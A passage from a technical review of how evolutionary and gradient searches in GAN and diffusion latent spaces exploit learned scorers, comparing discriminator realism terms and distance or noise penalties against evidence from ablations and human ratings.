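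A realism term may also delay exploitation without preventing it. Yan and colleagues report that their method largely avoided the problem while the aesthetics score was below 7, with some loss of quality later in training. A test that stopped at 6.0 would have missed that decline. The runs should continue well past a designer's usual budget, with the outside judges rating the best candidates at regular intervals. If quality peaks at the same target score with and without the realism term, the term has only changed how long the search takes to reach the peak.

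The outside judges must also not be used to make any choices along the way. Renz and colleagues sensibly advise stopping when control scores level off, but choosing the generation with the highest control score also selects for the control's errors. The same happens when a designer tries ten values of λ and keeps the one with the highest control score. Judging the final result then requires another scorer, or human raters, not used in those choices.

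## Does adding a GAN discriminator's output give better images?

Adding a discriminator to the fitness seems to make evolved images look cleaner, but it can also make them match the target less well. Most of the evidence comes from three latent evolution studies: the caption study by Galatolo and colleagues, and two led by Baptiste Rozière, *Tarsier* and the search for images resembling a reference picture. All three kept the discriminator's weights fixed during the search. None used a control scorer to test whether the discriminator reduces exploitation.

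### Fewer visible flaws

Before these studies, Yeh, Chen and colleagues used gradients to search a GAN's latent space for a picture that would fill the hole in a damaged photograph (*Semantic Image Inpainting with Deep Generative Models*, 2016). Their main loss compared the generated picture with the undamaged part of the photograph. A second term, log(1 − D(G(z))) with a weight of 0.003, penalised pictures that the discriminator rated as fake. They show a few examples in which the search gave implausible results without this term. They chose these examples to illustrate the problem, so we can't tell how common it was.

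Neumann and colleagues found something similar with evolution. They first assumed their generator would make a face from any latent vector, but the pictures turned abstract when they minimised hue or saturation without the discriminator. Including the discriminator brought back recognisable faces but limited them to the narrow range of colours described earlier.

Galatolo and colleagues compared pictures with and without the discriminator more systematically. They used three versions of StyleGAN2, a widely used image GAN, trained on faces, cars and churches. NSGA-II searched the 512 latent numbers for 500 generations to maximize the CLIP match and minimize the discriminator loss. The three captions described a blonde girl with glasses, a blue car in the snow and a gothic church in the city. They tried each caption on all three generators, with and without the discriminator, which gave nine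 pairs of pictures. They then judged the pictures by eye for quality (no visible artifacts) and relevance (no unexpected elements).

They concluded that the discriminator improved quality. It made no obvious difference in the easiest case, where the face generator's picture of the girl was good on both counts with or without it. The more interesting differences came from captions outside a generator's domain. Without the discriminator, the church generator produced a church and a blue blob shaped roughly like a car for the caption about a blue car. For the same caption, the face generator produced a man in the snow wearing a blue sweater.

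It is hard to say whether the blue blob is an exploit. CLIP presumably scored the picture as closer to the caption than a picture of an ordinary church, and in a sense it is. Someone who wanted a car would call it a failure, but someone who wanted a surreal picture might like it. The discriminator can't be used to decide whether it is an exploit, because it was trained only to tell real churches from generated ones. It will tend to penalise anything unlike a church, even when that matches the caption.

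Nine pairs are also very few. The paper shows one picture for each combination, so luck in the starting population could explain some of the differences. The researchers don't explain how they chose that picture from the Pareto front, and a candidate from the realistic end would look cleaner than one from the high-CLIP end of the same front. They also judged the pictures themselves, and presumably knew which ones were made with the discriminator.

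### Removing one term at a time

*Tarsier* has the most informative ablation. Roziere and colleagues evolved the noise inside a super-resolution GAN, which amounts to 27,600 numbers that the network's users normally set to zero. They used a version of CMA-ES that adapts the step size for each number separately but ignores correlations between them. The target score came from Koncept512, a network trained to predict how people rate the technical quality of photographs. (*EvolGAN* (2020) also used this scorer, to improve pictures by evolving latent vectors near a random starting point.)

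When the fitness was Koncept512 alone, the search exploited it by producing pictures with many artifacts that raised the score but looked unpleasant. Koncept512 was probably unreliable on such pictures. On photographs from the same collection as its training data, it is about as accurate as the average opinion of nine people, but on a different collection its accuracy drops to about that of one person.

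The full fitness has three parts:

C(z) = λ₁Q(z) + λ₂R(z) − λ₃‖z‖²/d

Q and R are the gains in quality and realism, compressed by the logarithm described earlier. The last term penalises large noise values, and d is the number of noise values. The discriminator accepts only squares of 128 by 128 pixels, so the program divides the picture into squares and uses the lowest realism score. One bad square lowers the score of the whole picture, whereas an average could hide it.

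Roziere and colleagues then removed terms by setting their weights to zero, and judged the pictures by eye.

| Terms left in the fitness | Effect on the pictures |
|---|---|
| Quality only | Heavy artifacts |
| Quality and noise penalty | Frequent small artifacts |
| Quality and discriminator | Sometimes slightly more detail than the full fitness, sometimes artifacts |
| Discriminator and noise penalty | Blurrier, close to the picture made without noise |

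The discriminator and the noise penalty each removed most of the artifacts on their own, but artifacts could still appear when either was missing. Their effects therefore overlap only partly.

The ablation also shows that a discriminator's score can dominate the search. When Roziere and colleagues used the raw gains instead of their logarithms, the search mostly improved whichever score was easier to raise. On two test sets, the median gain was 99.83 in realism but only 4.45 in quality. With the logarithms, the median quality gain rose to about 10 on the raw scale. (The paper gives 11.25, apparently because it omits the final subtraction of 1 when undoing the logarithm.) Artifacts were still uncommon with the raw gains, but the pictures were blurrier. Counting artifacts would therefore be a poor test of a realism term, because a search can avoid them by making dull, blurry pictures.

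*Tarsier* used outside judges to compare a search with all the safeguards to no search at all. People saw an evolved picture and the same picture made without noise, in random order, and preferred the evolved one for 75% of 20 images from one dataset and 77% of 30 from another. An automatic measure of perceptual quality, on which lower is better, improved on all six datasets. The largest improvement was from 3.21 to 2.79, but most were tiny, such as 2.49 to 2.47. The search did better on both measures, but these results don't show how much the discriminator contributed, because the raters saw no pictures from a search without it.

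### A cost in similarity to the target

Rozière and colleagues collected human ratings with and without the discriminator. The generator was trained on 5,640 photographs of textures, and they searched for a latent vector whose output resembled a given texture. They used two search methods: L-BFGS, which uses gradients, and a simple evolution strategy that usually replaces one or two latent numbers with random ones and keeps the better vector.

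For each of 100 target textures, five people picked the generated picture most similar to it. The published shares of the picks add up to about 100% across the two search methods and four fitness functions, so each person apparently chose from eight pictures per texture, one for each combination of method and function.

| Fitness | L-BFGS | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel similarity | 0.8% | 2.3% |
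| Pixel similarity, feature similarity and discriminator | 13.6% | 12.7% |
| Feature similarity and discriminator | 5.0% | 10.4% |
| Feature similarity | 26.1% | 29.2% |

Feature similarity measures how closely two pictures match in the internal features of an image-recognition network. Removing the discriminator from the feature-based fitness raised the share of choices won from 5.0% to 26.1% for L-BFGS and from 10.4% to 29.2% for the evolution strategy. Across both methods, pictures made without the discriminator won 55% of the choices, and those made with it won 15%. With around 500 choices, chance cannot plausibly explain a gap that large. Rozière and colleagues therefore named feature similarity alone as the best fitness for textures.

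The raters judged similarity, not realism, so the experiment shows how much similarity the images lost when the discriminator was added, but not whether they became more realistic. It also doesn't show whether the search exploited the scorer less. Checking that would require the learned similarity scores for the same images, to see whether the scorer overrated them by less when the fitness function included the discriminator.

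The loss of similarity may also be unusually large here because of the discriminator's weight. Rozière and colleagues had found a weight of 0.1 suitable for faces and clothing. If the texture discriminator gave larger scores, a smaller weight might have kept much of the similarity.

Their evidence for a benefit is weaker. They sorted random outputs by the discriminator's score and found that most of those with artifacts had low scores. On faces and clothing, including the discriminator led to slightly fewer artifacts. They judged both results by eye, and the first came from random outputs, the kind of generated image the discriminator saw in training. Evolved images may be harder for it to judge.

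A gradient-based study found a similar drawback when it evaluated the images with a separate network. To test how much information about a face-recognition network's training photographs can be recovered from the network, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022), in *Plug & Play Attacks*, searched StyleGAN2's latent space for faces that it would assign to a particular person. A second network, trained separately on the same photographs, identified the intended person in 93.95% of the faces from the standard search, which had no discriminator, but in only 79.43% when the fitness included one. Fréchet Inception Distance, measured against the real photographs, hardly improved, from 46.30 to 45.64.

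Struppek and colleagues had expected adding the discriminator's output to have a drawback, because their generator was trained on portraits that included the whole head and a background, whereas the recognition network was trained on photographs showing mainly the face. A discriminator trained with the generator gives higher scores to the first kind of picture, even when the target is the second kind. The same problem affects any search for something rare or absent in the GAN's training data, like the blue car in the church generator.

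Another safeguard worked much better in the same experiment. The researchers made 100 randomly cropped and resized copies of each finished picture, averaged the copies' target scores, and kept the 50 pictures for each person with the highest averages. This selection raised the second network's success rate from 80.46% to 93.95%. Scores that stay high after such changes are less likely to depend on a fragile error in the scorer, and the check needs no discriminator.

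This comes closest to a comparison with a control scorer, but it doesn't settle whether the discriminator reduced exploitation. The ablation doesn't include the target scores reached with the discriminator. If these also fell, the search may just have made less progress towards the target. The two networks may also share some errors because they learned from the same photographs.

### Is a limit on the latent vector enough?

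A much simpler term might give the same benefit. *Parametric generation of conditional geological realizations using generative neural networks* (2018) argues that, once a GAN's training has fully converged, a penalty based on the latent vector's distribution can be as effective as the discriminator. The discriminator then can't rank images made from ordinary latent vectors, so it can only steer the search away from unusual vectors, which a formula can do without running a second network.

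The paper illustrates this with a generator that computes G(z) = 2z + 1, where z lies between 0 and 1. Its outputs run from 1 to 3, and the ideal discriminator gives one half inside that range and zero outside it. Rejecting outputs with a discriminator score of zero therefore has the same effect as rejecting any z outside the range from 0 to 1.

Real training does not reach this ideal, and the *Tarsier* ablation suggests that the discriminator then helps, since small artifacts were frequent when the search had only the noise penalty. Neumann and colleagues also found that keeping latent values near zero preserved realism less well than using the discriminator, but this was a poor test of the simpler approach. If their 100 latent numbers came from a standard normal distribution, ordinary vectors had a length of about 10, and a vector near zero was as unlike the generator's usual training inputs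 as a very long one.

A fairer test would keep every vector at its ordinary length and add the discriminator to only half the runs. The texture experiment came close, because its generator rescales every latent vector to a standard length. But its raters chose the most similar picture, so the result can't show whether the discriminator made the textures more realistic.

### Realism also depends on the search method

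Changing the search method can improve realism without a realism term in the fitness. *Paint by Word* (2021) used CLIP to guide a search of StyleGAN2's latent space for pictures of birds matching a description, with no discriminator in the fitness. It compared CMA-ES with Adam, a common gradient method. People rated the CMA-ES pictures as more accurate and more realistic, although a gradient search can reach a better CLIP score.

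Rozière and colleagues found something similar for clothing, with a discriminator in the fitness. L-BFGS generally reached better fitness values than evolutionary methods. But when the fitness combined pixels, features and the discriminator, people picked the L-BFGS images as most similar only 13.5% of the time. They picked those from differential evolution, which makes new candidates from the differences between existing ones, 35.2% of the time. Rozière and colleagues suggest that evolutionary methods prefer stable solutions, whose fitness changes little when the vector changes. L-BFGS may therefore have gained some of its extra fitness by exploiting the scorer despite the discriminator. On faces, however, raters preferred the gradient methods, so evolution's advantage doesn't hold for every generator.

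## Can the search fool the realism term too?

Once a realism term is part of the fitness, selection favours its errors along with the target scorer's. The selection model used earlier gives a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose the fitness is the plain sum of a target score and a realism score, each consisting of a true value and an error, and all four parts are independent and equally variable. The best of 1,000 candidates then has an expected fitness of 6.48, with 1.62 coming from each part. With the target score alone, the winner had 2.29 of quality and 2.29 of error. Adding the realism term therefore reduces both the quality and the error in the target score by about 30%, and makes the picture more realistic by 1.62. But the realism score rises by 3.24, and half of that rise is error.

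A real discriminator could do better or worse than this, depending on how it scores the unusual pictures that a search turns up.

### What a discriminator's output measures

For any one kind of picture x, let p_data(x) be its probability in the training data and p_G(x) its probability among the generator's random outputs. (For images these are strictly probability densities, but the argument is the same.) The discriminator's training objective contains the term

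p_data(x) log D(x) + p_G(x) log(1 − D(x))

and the output that maximises this term is

D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_G(x))

Even a perfect discriminator only compares how likely a picture is among real examples with how likely it is among random generator outputs. Its output is the probability that the picture is real if the picture was drawn from an equal mix of the two, but an evolved picture comes from neither.

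Suppose an odd picture has a probability of 10⁻⁹ in the data and 10⁻¹² under the generator. A perfect discriminator outputs 0.999 for it, because the picture is a thousand times as common in the data as among the generator's outputs, even though it is almost impossible in both. An ordinary picture with a probability of 0.001 in the data and 0.002 under the generator gets 0.33. A search that maximises the discriminator's output would therefore select the odd picture over the ordinary one. The generator would make the odd picture only about once in a trillion random draws, but evolution could reach it much sooner.

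A real discriminator is also unlikely to have learned the right ratio for such a picture. Each kind of picture counts in training in proportion to p_data + p_G, which here is about one in a billion. A training set of 70,000 photographs would contain 0.00007 of them on average. Training therefore puts almost no constraint on the output for this picture, which could be anything. If the discriminator is frozen, the error also stays in place however often the search exploits it. (Retraining the discriminator on the search's own products is one proposed remedy.)

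Discriminators can also score ordinary photographs in strange ways. In *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator*, Grissom, Lei and colleagues (2024) used the published discriminator of StyleGAN3, the successor to StyleGAN2, to score its own training photographs of faces. Scores rose steadily with brightness, although very bright photographs were uncommon. The few reddest pictures had exceptionally high scores, and pink hair, though rare, appeared in many of the 100 top-scoring photographs. Human raters labelled none of those 100 faces as Black, but Black faces were the largest group among the 100 lowest-scoring photographs.

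All of these photographs were real, so the differences in score can't reflect differences in realism. Grissom and colleagues ran no search, but a search with this discriminator in its fitness function could raise its score by making faces brighter, redder and lighter-skinned. The density ratio may explain part of the pattern, because a perfect discriminator would also give pink hair a high score if the generator made it even more rarely than it occurs in the data. Even then, the realism term would favour pink hair whether or not it made the picture more convincing.

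### Why the ratio is safer for sampling than for search

On typical outputs, however, the ratio contains useful information about the generator's mistakes. Che, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Your GAN is Secretly an Energy-based Model*, worked out how to use it. Let d(x) be the discriminator's raw score, before its conversion to a probability. For a perfect discriminator,

p_data(x) = p_G(x) e^d(x)

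so weighting each of the generator's outputs by e^d(x) corrects the generator's distribution to match the real one. Che and colleagues do this in the latent space, by drawing latent vectors with a probability proportional to

p₀(z) e^d(G(z))

where p₀ is the distribution of latent vectors used in training. Their method, discriminator-driven latent sampling, changes a vector in many small steps. Each step follows the gradient towards higher probability and adds random noise. The noise keeps the vector from settling at the highest point, so over a long run it visits each region about as often as the formula requires.

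The method improved measures that it did not use in sampling. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, it reduced the Fréchet Inception Distance of one GAN from 21.7 to 15.42. The Inception Score, which is higher when a recognition network classifies the pictures confidently and they cover many categories, rose from 8.22 to 9.09. In a test with artificial two-dimensional data in 25 clusters, the share of generated points close to a cluster rose from 70% to 98%, and the method kept every cluster that the generator had covered.

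These results support using a discriminator, but sampling has a protection against rare errors that a search lacks. The generator makes the almost impossible picture, which has a ratio of 1,000, only once in 10¹² draws, so the sampler would produce it once in 10⁹ draws, as often as it occurs in the data. A search that maximises the discriminator's score ignores the factor p₀(z) and looks for the highest ratio, however rarely the generator makes the picture. The noise penalty in *Tarsier* roughly restores this factor, because the logarithm of a normal distribution falls with the squared length of the vector. But that search still picks the candidate with the highest total instead of sampling in proportion to it.

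In *Discriminator optimal transport*, Tanaka (2019) used gradients to move generated points towards higher discriminator scores, with and without a penalty for moving far from their starting positions. Without the penalty, the points packed too tightly around the cluster centres in the 25-cluster data, and the spiral data lost many of the points near the true curve. With the penalty, the points kept the spiral's shape and some of the generator's blur was removed.

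For photographs, the result also depended on where the program made its changes. When Tanaka changed the pixels directly, the picture looked like meaningless noise, even with the penalty for distance. Changing the latent vector instead cleaned up the picture and kept it recognisable. On CIFAR-10, the latent version improved one GAN's Fréchet Inception Distance from 20.74 to 15.78. But he warns that if the discriminator has too much weight relative to the penalty, the method amounts to raising the discriminator's score alone and can easily make the Fréchet Inception Distance worse.

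He also tried discriminators from other GANs on a single generator. All five he tested helped, reducing the distance from 25.8 to between about 21 and 24.5. A discriminator can't give the exact ratio for a generator it never trained with, so these had presumably learned something about flaws that different generators share. This is encouraging for using a discriminator as a realism term, at least when the changes are small.

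### Selecting on a realism score alone

Neither method is evolutionary. Clare and Correia (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Examples through Latent Space Exploration of Generative Adversarial Networks*, ran a genetic algorithm whose fitness was based only on the discriminator. They called the method GLASSE. Their GAN had learned to draw handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 examples, and could draw a requested digit. They wanted digits that people would read correctly and a classifier would not, but the classifier played no part in the fitness, which was

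f(z) = 1 − |L(G(z)) − 0.5|

Here L is the discriminator's loss (its error) on the picture, not its output. They chose a loss of 0.5 as the border between real and fake, though with their cross-entropy loss the exact border would be 0.69. A loss of 0.5 is still fairly close, since it corresponds to an output of about 0.61 or 0.39, depending on which label the program treats as correct.

The population held 100 latent vectors and evolved for 40 generations. In the 30 runs for the digit zero, the best candidate came very close to the target loss within the first few generations. The search could therefore quickly bring the discriminator to a chosen level of uncertainty.

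Clare and Correia then ran the search for all ten digits, which gave about 40,000 candidates per run. They kept those whose loss was within 0.01 of the target and which a separate classifier misread with a confidence above one half. On average, 616 candidates per run, or 1.5%, met both criteria. A second network also misread 82% of these, and a third, which had a built-in defence against such attacks, misread 83%. The pictures that the second network is known to have misread make up about 1.3% of all candidates.

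It is less clear how often the discriminator was wrong. If a picture looks like a proper zero and a classifier reads it as a six, the classifier is wrong and the discriminator's score may be fair. The discriminator was wrong if it gave a high score to a picture that looks like noise or shows the wrong digit. It received the requested digit along with the picture, so it should have marked down wrong digits too. Clare and Correia found both kinds of picture among the 616. They consider them rare because the selected pictures mixed with the real digits on a map that places similar images close together, but they give no count.

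Mutation alone may also have caused many of the misreadings. Each mutation added noise with a standard deviation of 3 to about a tenth of the latent numbers. Over 40 generations, each number would mutate about four times, which would raise its variance from 1 to 37 and make the vector about six times as long as those used in training. The number of misread zeros grew over the generations, as expected from drift of this size. Runs with the same mutations but random selection would show how much of the growth came from selecting on the discriminator.

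*EvolGAN* has better evidence on whether the pictures improved, because people compared them with ordinary outputs. Its fitness function used only the rating from Koncept512, the predictor of photographic quality that *Tarsier* also used. With no separate target score, the search selected only for the kind of quality that a realism term is meant to protect.

| Pictures | Latent numbers free to change | Candidates per search | Evolved picture preferred |
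|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | All at once | 300 | 83.7% |
| Horses | All at once | 300 | 70.4% |
| Artworks | All at once | 300 | 69.2% |
| Mountains | About one at a time | 500 | 73.3% |
| Pokémon | All at once | 20 | 0% (0 of 24) |
| Pokémon | Up to a seventh at a time | 500 | 36.8% |
| Pokémon | About one at a time | 500 | 55% |

The scorer, Koncept512, clearly helped for cats, horses and artworks. On drawings of Pokémon, the same scorer and the same kind of search produced almost uniform dark images, and people preferred the original every time. Koncept512 had been trained on about 10,000 rated photographs, so its scores for drawings were unreliable. It worked well on mountain pictures, which came from the same GAN design as the Pokémon drawings but trained on photographs.

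The failure needed very little searching. When all the latent numbers can change at once, each new candidate is a fresh random draw, so the search only picked the highest-scoring of 20 ordinary outputs. It built up no mutations and never left the region where the generator trained. Almost blank pictures must already have been fairly common among the generator's outputs, and Koncept512 rated them above the recognisable drawings. A discriminator trained on the same drawings might have caught this error, because it learns from the mistakes its generator makes often. It is weak on rare pictures, whereas a general quality scorer can fail on common ones if they are unlike its training data.

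Keeping the search close to its starting point prevented most of the damage, but it did not make the scorer useful for drawings. The longest of these runs, with 6,000 candidates, won 56.3% of 92 comparisons, too close to half to show an improvement. *EvolGAN* also tried a scorer of artistic appeal in place of Koncept512. People preferred the resulting cats 47% of the time and the artworks 56%, so raising that score brought no clear gain even on pictures closer to the scorer's usual material.

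### Realistic faces of the wrong person

A realism term can also score a picture's realism correctly and still miss the exploit. The face-recognition experiment by Struppek and colleagues was a model inversion attack, which tries to reveal what a person in a network's training photographs looks like. Such attacks often include a prior term that keeps the face natural. Researchers usually judge these attacks as Struppek and colleagues did, by whether a second network trained on the same photographs also identifies the intended person.

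*Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) compared this measure with the answers of Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose model that accepts both pictures and text. For each reconstructed face, Gemini was given four real photographs of the target and asked whether all the pictures showed the same person. In one test of Struppek and colleagues' method, the second network accepted 91% of the reconstructions and Gemini only 28%. The second network accepted 95% of the faces that Gemini confirmed and 90% of those that Gemini rejected, so it barely distinguished the two groups.

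The pattern held for other methods. In the tests on undefended networks, the second network accepted 41% to 99% of the faces that Gemini rejected. These errors do not depend on gradients from the recognition network. In one test, the attacker received only the name that the recognition network chose, without scores, and the second network still accepted 79% of the rejected faces.

To check that the search was responsible, Ho and colleagues gave the second networks photographs of strangers, each paired at random with a target. The networks matched fewer than 1% of the strangers to their targets, compared with 74% to 98% of the failed reconstructions in the same experiment. Random strangers are an easy test, because a failed reconstruction may share the target's age, sex and hairstyle. Photographs of look-alikes would have been a fairer comparison. Gemini's answers are also an imperfect standard.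 When human judgements were the reference, the second networks accepted 44% of the non-matching faces, which is still a high error rate but near the bottom of the range based on Gemini.

A discriminator might not have caught these failures, because a face can look natural and still belong to the wrong person. Ho and colleagues attribute the shared errors to both networks having learned the same task from the same photographs. A discriminator learns a different task, so it may share fewer errors with the target scorer than a near-copy used as a safeguard would. But once the discriminator is part of the fitness function, the search no longer depends on shared errors, because it can select for images that exploit the discriminator's own errors.

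Their tests of defended networks give some support to the explanation. With one defence, which changes the labels used to train the first network, the second network accepted 15% of the failures, down from 83%, but also only 31% of the faces that Gemini confirmed, down from 90%. So most of the change came from the second network rejecting more faces of both kinds, and only part of it from getting better at telling them apart.

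The study also changes how we should read the earlier result from Struppek and colleagues, in which adding a discriminator lowered their second network's success rate from 94% to 79%. If many of the original successes were false matches, some of that apparent loss may have been a reduction in exploitation. We would need human ratings of both sets of faces to find out.

### Is it easier to detect exploits than to avoid them?

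A target scorer combined with a minimum level of realism resembles a common design in computer security, a classifier that can reject suspicious inputs. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that for small changes to an input, recognising that something is wrong and giving the right answer are closely linked tasks, even though the design is appealing because the first seems easier.

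An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually only slightly, to make a classifier give the wrong label. Take a classifier with a reject option and an original input x. The system is robust at distance ε around x if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within distance ε, either gives the correct label or rejects the input. Tramèr showed how to turn such a system into a classifier that never rejects anything and is correct for all changes up to ε/2. Given an altered input x̂, it works as follows:

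1. Run the original system on x̂. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, look for another input x′ within ε/2 of x̂ that it does not reject, and use the label it gives to x′.

Step 2 always finds an x′, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts it. Any x′ it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so by the definition of robustness its label must be correct. The search in step 2 would usually be far too slow to be practical, but it needs no extra training data. Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into an equally slow detector that is robust at ε.

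Tramèr used the proof to check the claims of 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed performance implied a classifier far more robust than any then known. One detector's results implied a classifier with 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes of size 1.45, when the best known classifier reached 30%. Most of the detectors had been tested only on a fixed set of attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector as well as fool the classifier, and stronger attacks later broke some of them.

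The theorem doesn't apply directly to latent evolution. It assumes that the correct label stays the same within the allowed distance, whereas a latent search is supposed to change what the picture shows and may move much further. It also concerns the worst possible input, which a search might never find. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that a simple add-on can catch all of the target scorer's errors. A discriminator that could do this would contain much of the knowledge that the target scorer lacks, but it was trained for a different task.

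Software that detects AI-generated images can be fooled by someone who keeps altering a fake until the software accepts it. A search could exploit a realism term in the same way, so checking the term on random outputs, as Rozière and colleagues did, is not enough. A realism term needs a test in which the search selects for its score and people then rate the highest-scoring pictures.

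## Does penalising distance from the data or the starting point work better?

A discriminator is a learned model, so a search can select for its errors. A distance penalty can avoid this problem if it uses a fixed formula to measure how far the search has moved. Designers use three kinds of distance penalty. One penalises latent vectors that the generator would rarely have received in training, another penalises vectors far from the search's starting point, and the third penalises changes in the pictures, however far the vector has moved.

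The evidence for distance penalties is somewhat better than the evidence for discriminators, because several studies checked the results with people or with scorers that were not part of the fitness function. But nearly all of it comes from gradient searches of diffusion models or from reinforcement learning.

### Why a vector's length says little

A penalty on squared length, like the one in *Tarsier*, favours a vector of all zeros, which random draws almost never come close to. In *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024) gave an all-zero vector to Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator, and the resulting picture showed nothing recognisable.

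A better penalty uses the probability of the vector's length. Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025), in *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*, give the usual form for a vector of d numbers:

‖z‖²/2 − (d − 1) log ‖z‖

This penalty is smallest when the squared length is d − 1, so it penalises vectors that are too short or too long. But it constrains only length. A vector of 512 ones has a length of 22.6, the same as an ordinary vector, so it gets almost no penalty even though training would never have produced it. Tang and colleagues also built a vector by repeating one random quarter four times. Its length would be close to ordinary, but the picture was again poor.

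Hwang and colleagues found the same problem in FLUX, an image generator whose latent vector has 65,536 numbers. Vectors whose individual values followed the normal distribution still gave visibly worse pictures if the values formed patterns. Their penalty also checks the power spectrum, which measures how strongly the vector varies at each frequency. It compares averages over groups of 16 frequencies with the expected average, because pushing each frequency towards its most likely strength would make all the strengths equal, which never happens in random noise. In gradient searches for better aesthetics and closer matches to captions, this penalty gave the best results of those they compared.

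### Penalising improbable noise

A diffusion model's starting noise serves as its latent vector. Some versions also add fresh noise at every denoising step, so the picture depends on all of these noise arrays. Direct noise optimization (DNO), from Tang and colleagues, uses gradients to adjust all of them. With 50 steps, the search can change about 50 times as many numbers as it could with the starting noise alone.

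Their penalty estimates how improbable the noise is:

1. The program shuffles the vector and cuts it into m pieces of k numbers each. The default is k = 2.
2. It averages the pieces and takes the length of the result, M₁. For ordinary noise this is close to zero.
3. It multiplies each piece by its own transpose, averages the resulting k × k matrices and measures how far the average is from the identity matrix. This distance, M₂, is large if the numbers have the wrong variance or tend to rise and fall together.
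4. It converts M₁ and M₂ into upper limits, p₁ and p₂, on the probability that random noise would give values so large.

The first limit is p₁ = 2 exp(−mM₁²/2k), or 1 if that is smaller. The second has a similar exponential form. The search then maximises

S(G(z)) + γ E[log p₁ + log p₂]

where E is the average over random shuffles and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Take a vector of 16,384 ones, the size of the starting noise in Stable Diffusion 1.5. With k = 2 there are 8,192 pieces, M₁² is 2, and log p₁ is about −4,095. For ordinary noise both logarithms are usually zero or close to it.

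The drawback of shuffling is that an average over all possible orders depends only on which numbers the vector contains, not on how they are arranged. Sorting ordinary noise from its lowest value to its highest would not change the penalty, even though it would turn the noise into a smooth gradient. Hwang and colleagues also shuffle the vector, so their penalty should have the same weakness on average.

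Tang and colleagues first tested the penalty by optimising images for brightness with prompts that asked for black animals, and for darkness with prompts that asked for white ones. These targets are simple formulas, but they make failures easy to see. Without the penalty, a black duck became a white duck after 50 steps. Across 1,000 random seeds, the penalty slowed the search slightly, but the penalised pictures scored higher throughout on two separate models that rate how well a picture fits its caption. The paper also shows pairs of pictures with almost the same brightness or darkness, in which only the animal generated without the penalty had the wrong colour.

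The second test used an aesthetics score and two models of human preferences, PickScore and HPSv2. The search maximised one of the three, and the other two served as controls. The penalty made less difference here, partly because the noise became improbable more slowly without it. When the target was the aesthetics score, the penalty barely changed the speed of the search, but it stopped both control scores from falling. This is close to a comparison at equal target score, and it favours the penalty. However, the controls are also learned models and may share some of the target's errors, and no people rated the pictures.

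Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty does nothing against exploits that look much like the generator's ordinary output but take advantage of a shortcut in the scorer.

### Staying close to the starting vector

A starting-point penalty subtracts λ‖z − z₀‖² from the fitness, where z₀ is the vector at the start of the search. Small changes to an ordinary vector leave most of its random arrangement intact, so this penalty avoids some of the problems with length. But it also rules out most good pictures, because two independent vectors of 512 standard normal numbers are typically about 32 apart, and a limit of 5, for example, would confine the search to a very small part of the latent space. In *EvolGAN*, staying close to the start prevented most of the damage to the Pokémon drawings without clearly improving them.

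How far the search can safely move also depends on the direction. Harada, Aihara and Sakai (2023), in *Trained Latent Space Navigation to Prevent Lack of Photorealism in Generated Images*, used gradients to search StyleGAN2 for landscapes with a high aesthetics score. They wanted pictures unlike the starting one, so their distance term pulled the squared distance towards 100 instead of towards zero. The pictures gradually lost their realism. This shows that controlling distance alone is not enough to keep pictures realistic when the search has to move away from the start, though it doesn't test a penalty for doing so.

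Their remedy uses StyleGAN's mapping network, which converts the normally distributed vector into a second vector that controls the picture. Before each step, the program calculates how strongly a small change to the first vector in each direction affects the second. It then allows long moves in directions where the effect is strong and only short ones where it is weak. In a test with 1,000 random starts and 500 steps each, pictures from unrestricted straight-line moves lost their realism, while pictures from restricted moves kept it and had a better Fréchet Inception Distance. The restricted aesthetics search also produced realistic-looking pictures, but the researchers judged these by eye. They did not use a control scorer to check whether the aesthetics scores were inflated, which can happen even when a landscape looks realistic.

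### Penalising change in the picture

According to Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *MIRA*, penalties on the noise are insufficient because small changes in noise can produce very different pictures. Their method, also called MIRA, penalises the change in output instead. It measures this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two distributions P and Q is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log[P(x)/Q(x)]

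The divergence of a distribution P from a distribution Q is zero if they are the same, and large if P often produces things that are rare under Q. MIRA maximises the target score minus β times the divergence between the pictures expected from the current noise and those expected from the original noise.

Zhai and colleagues support their argument with a simplified generator that starts with a single number z, repeatedly multiplies it by θ and adds noise with standard deviation σ. If θ is greater than 1 and there are many steps, the divergence between the outputs from two starting values is about

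(θ² − 1)(z₁ − z₂)²/(2σ²)

With σ = 1 and starting values 0.1 apart, the divergence is about 0.001 for θ = 1.1 but about 0.5 for θ = 10, so no single limit on distance works for every generator. But for any one generator in this example, halving the distance cuts the divergence to a quarter, so a suitable limit on the noise would still control the output.

The exact divergence is impractical to compute for images, so MIRA replaces it with S₀ − S. Here S is a weighted sum, over all the denoising steps, of the squared lengths of the model's score vectors (the gradients of the log probability of the partly denoised picture), and S₀ is the same sum for the original noise. The published program computes S₀ once, and a constant doesn't affect which noise scores highest, so the search in effect maximises the target score plus βS. That total includes no comparison between the new picture and the original.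 Unlike a true divergence, S₀ − S can be negative, and a strong search might raise S just to increase the total.

When both methods optimised the aesthetics score on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 100 volunteers preferred MIRA's pictures to DNO's in 80.3% of comparisons. MIRA's pictures also drifted less from a set of 900 ordinary pictures from the same generator. They scored 0.063 on CMMD, which compares the features of two sets of pictures, while DNO's scored 0.281.

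However, MIRA had hardly raised the target score. The table also includes a simple alternative, generating 50 ordinary pictures and keeping the one with the highest score. The last column shows how often GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, preferred each method's picture to one from the original generator.

| Method | Mean aesthetics score | Minutes per picture | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
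| Original generator | 5.367 | 0.04 | – |
| Best of 50 | 6.111 | 1.64 | 55.6% |
| MIRA | 5.646 | 5 | 60.0% |
| DNO | 9.044 | 5 | 42.2% |

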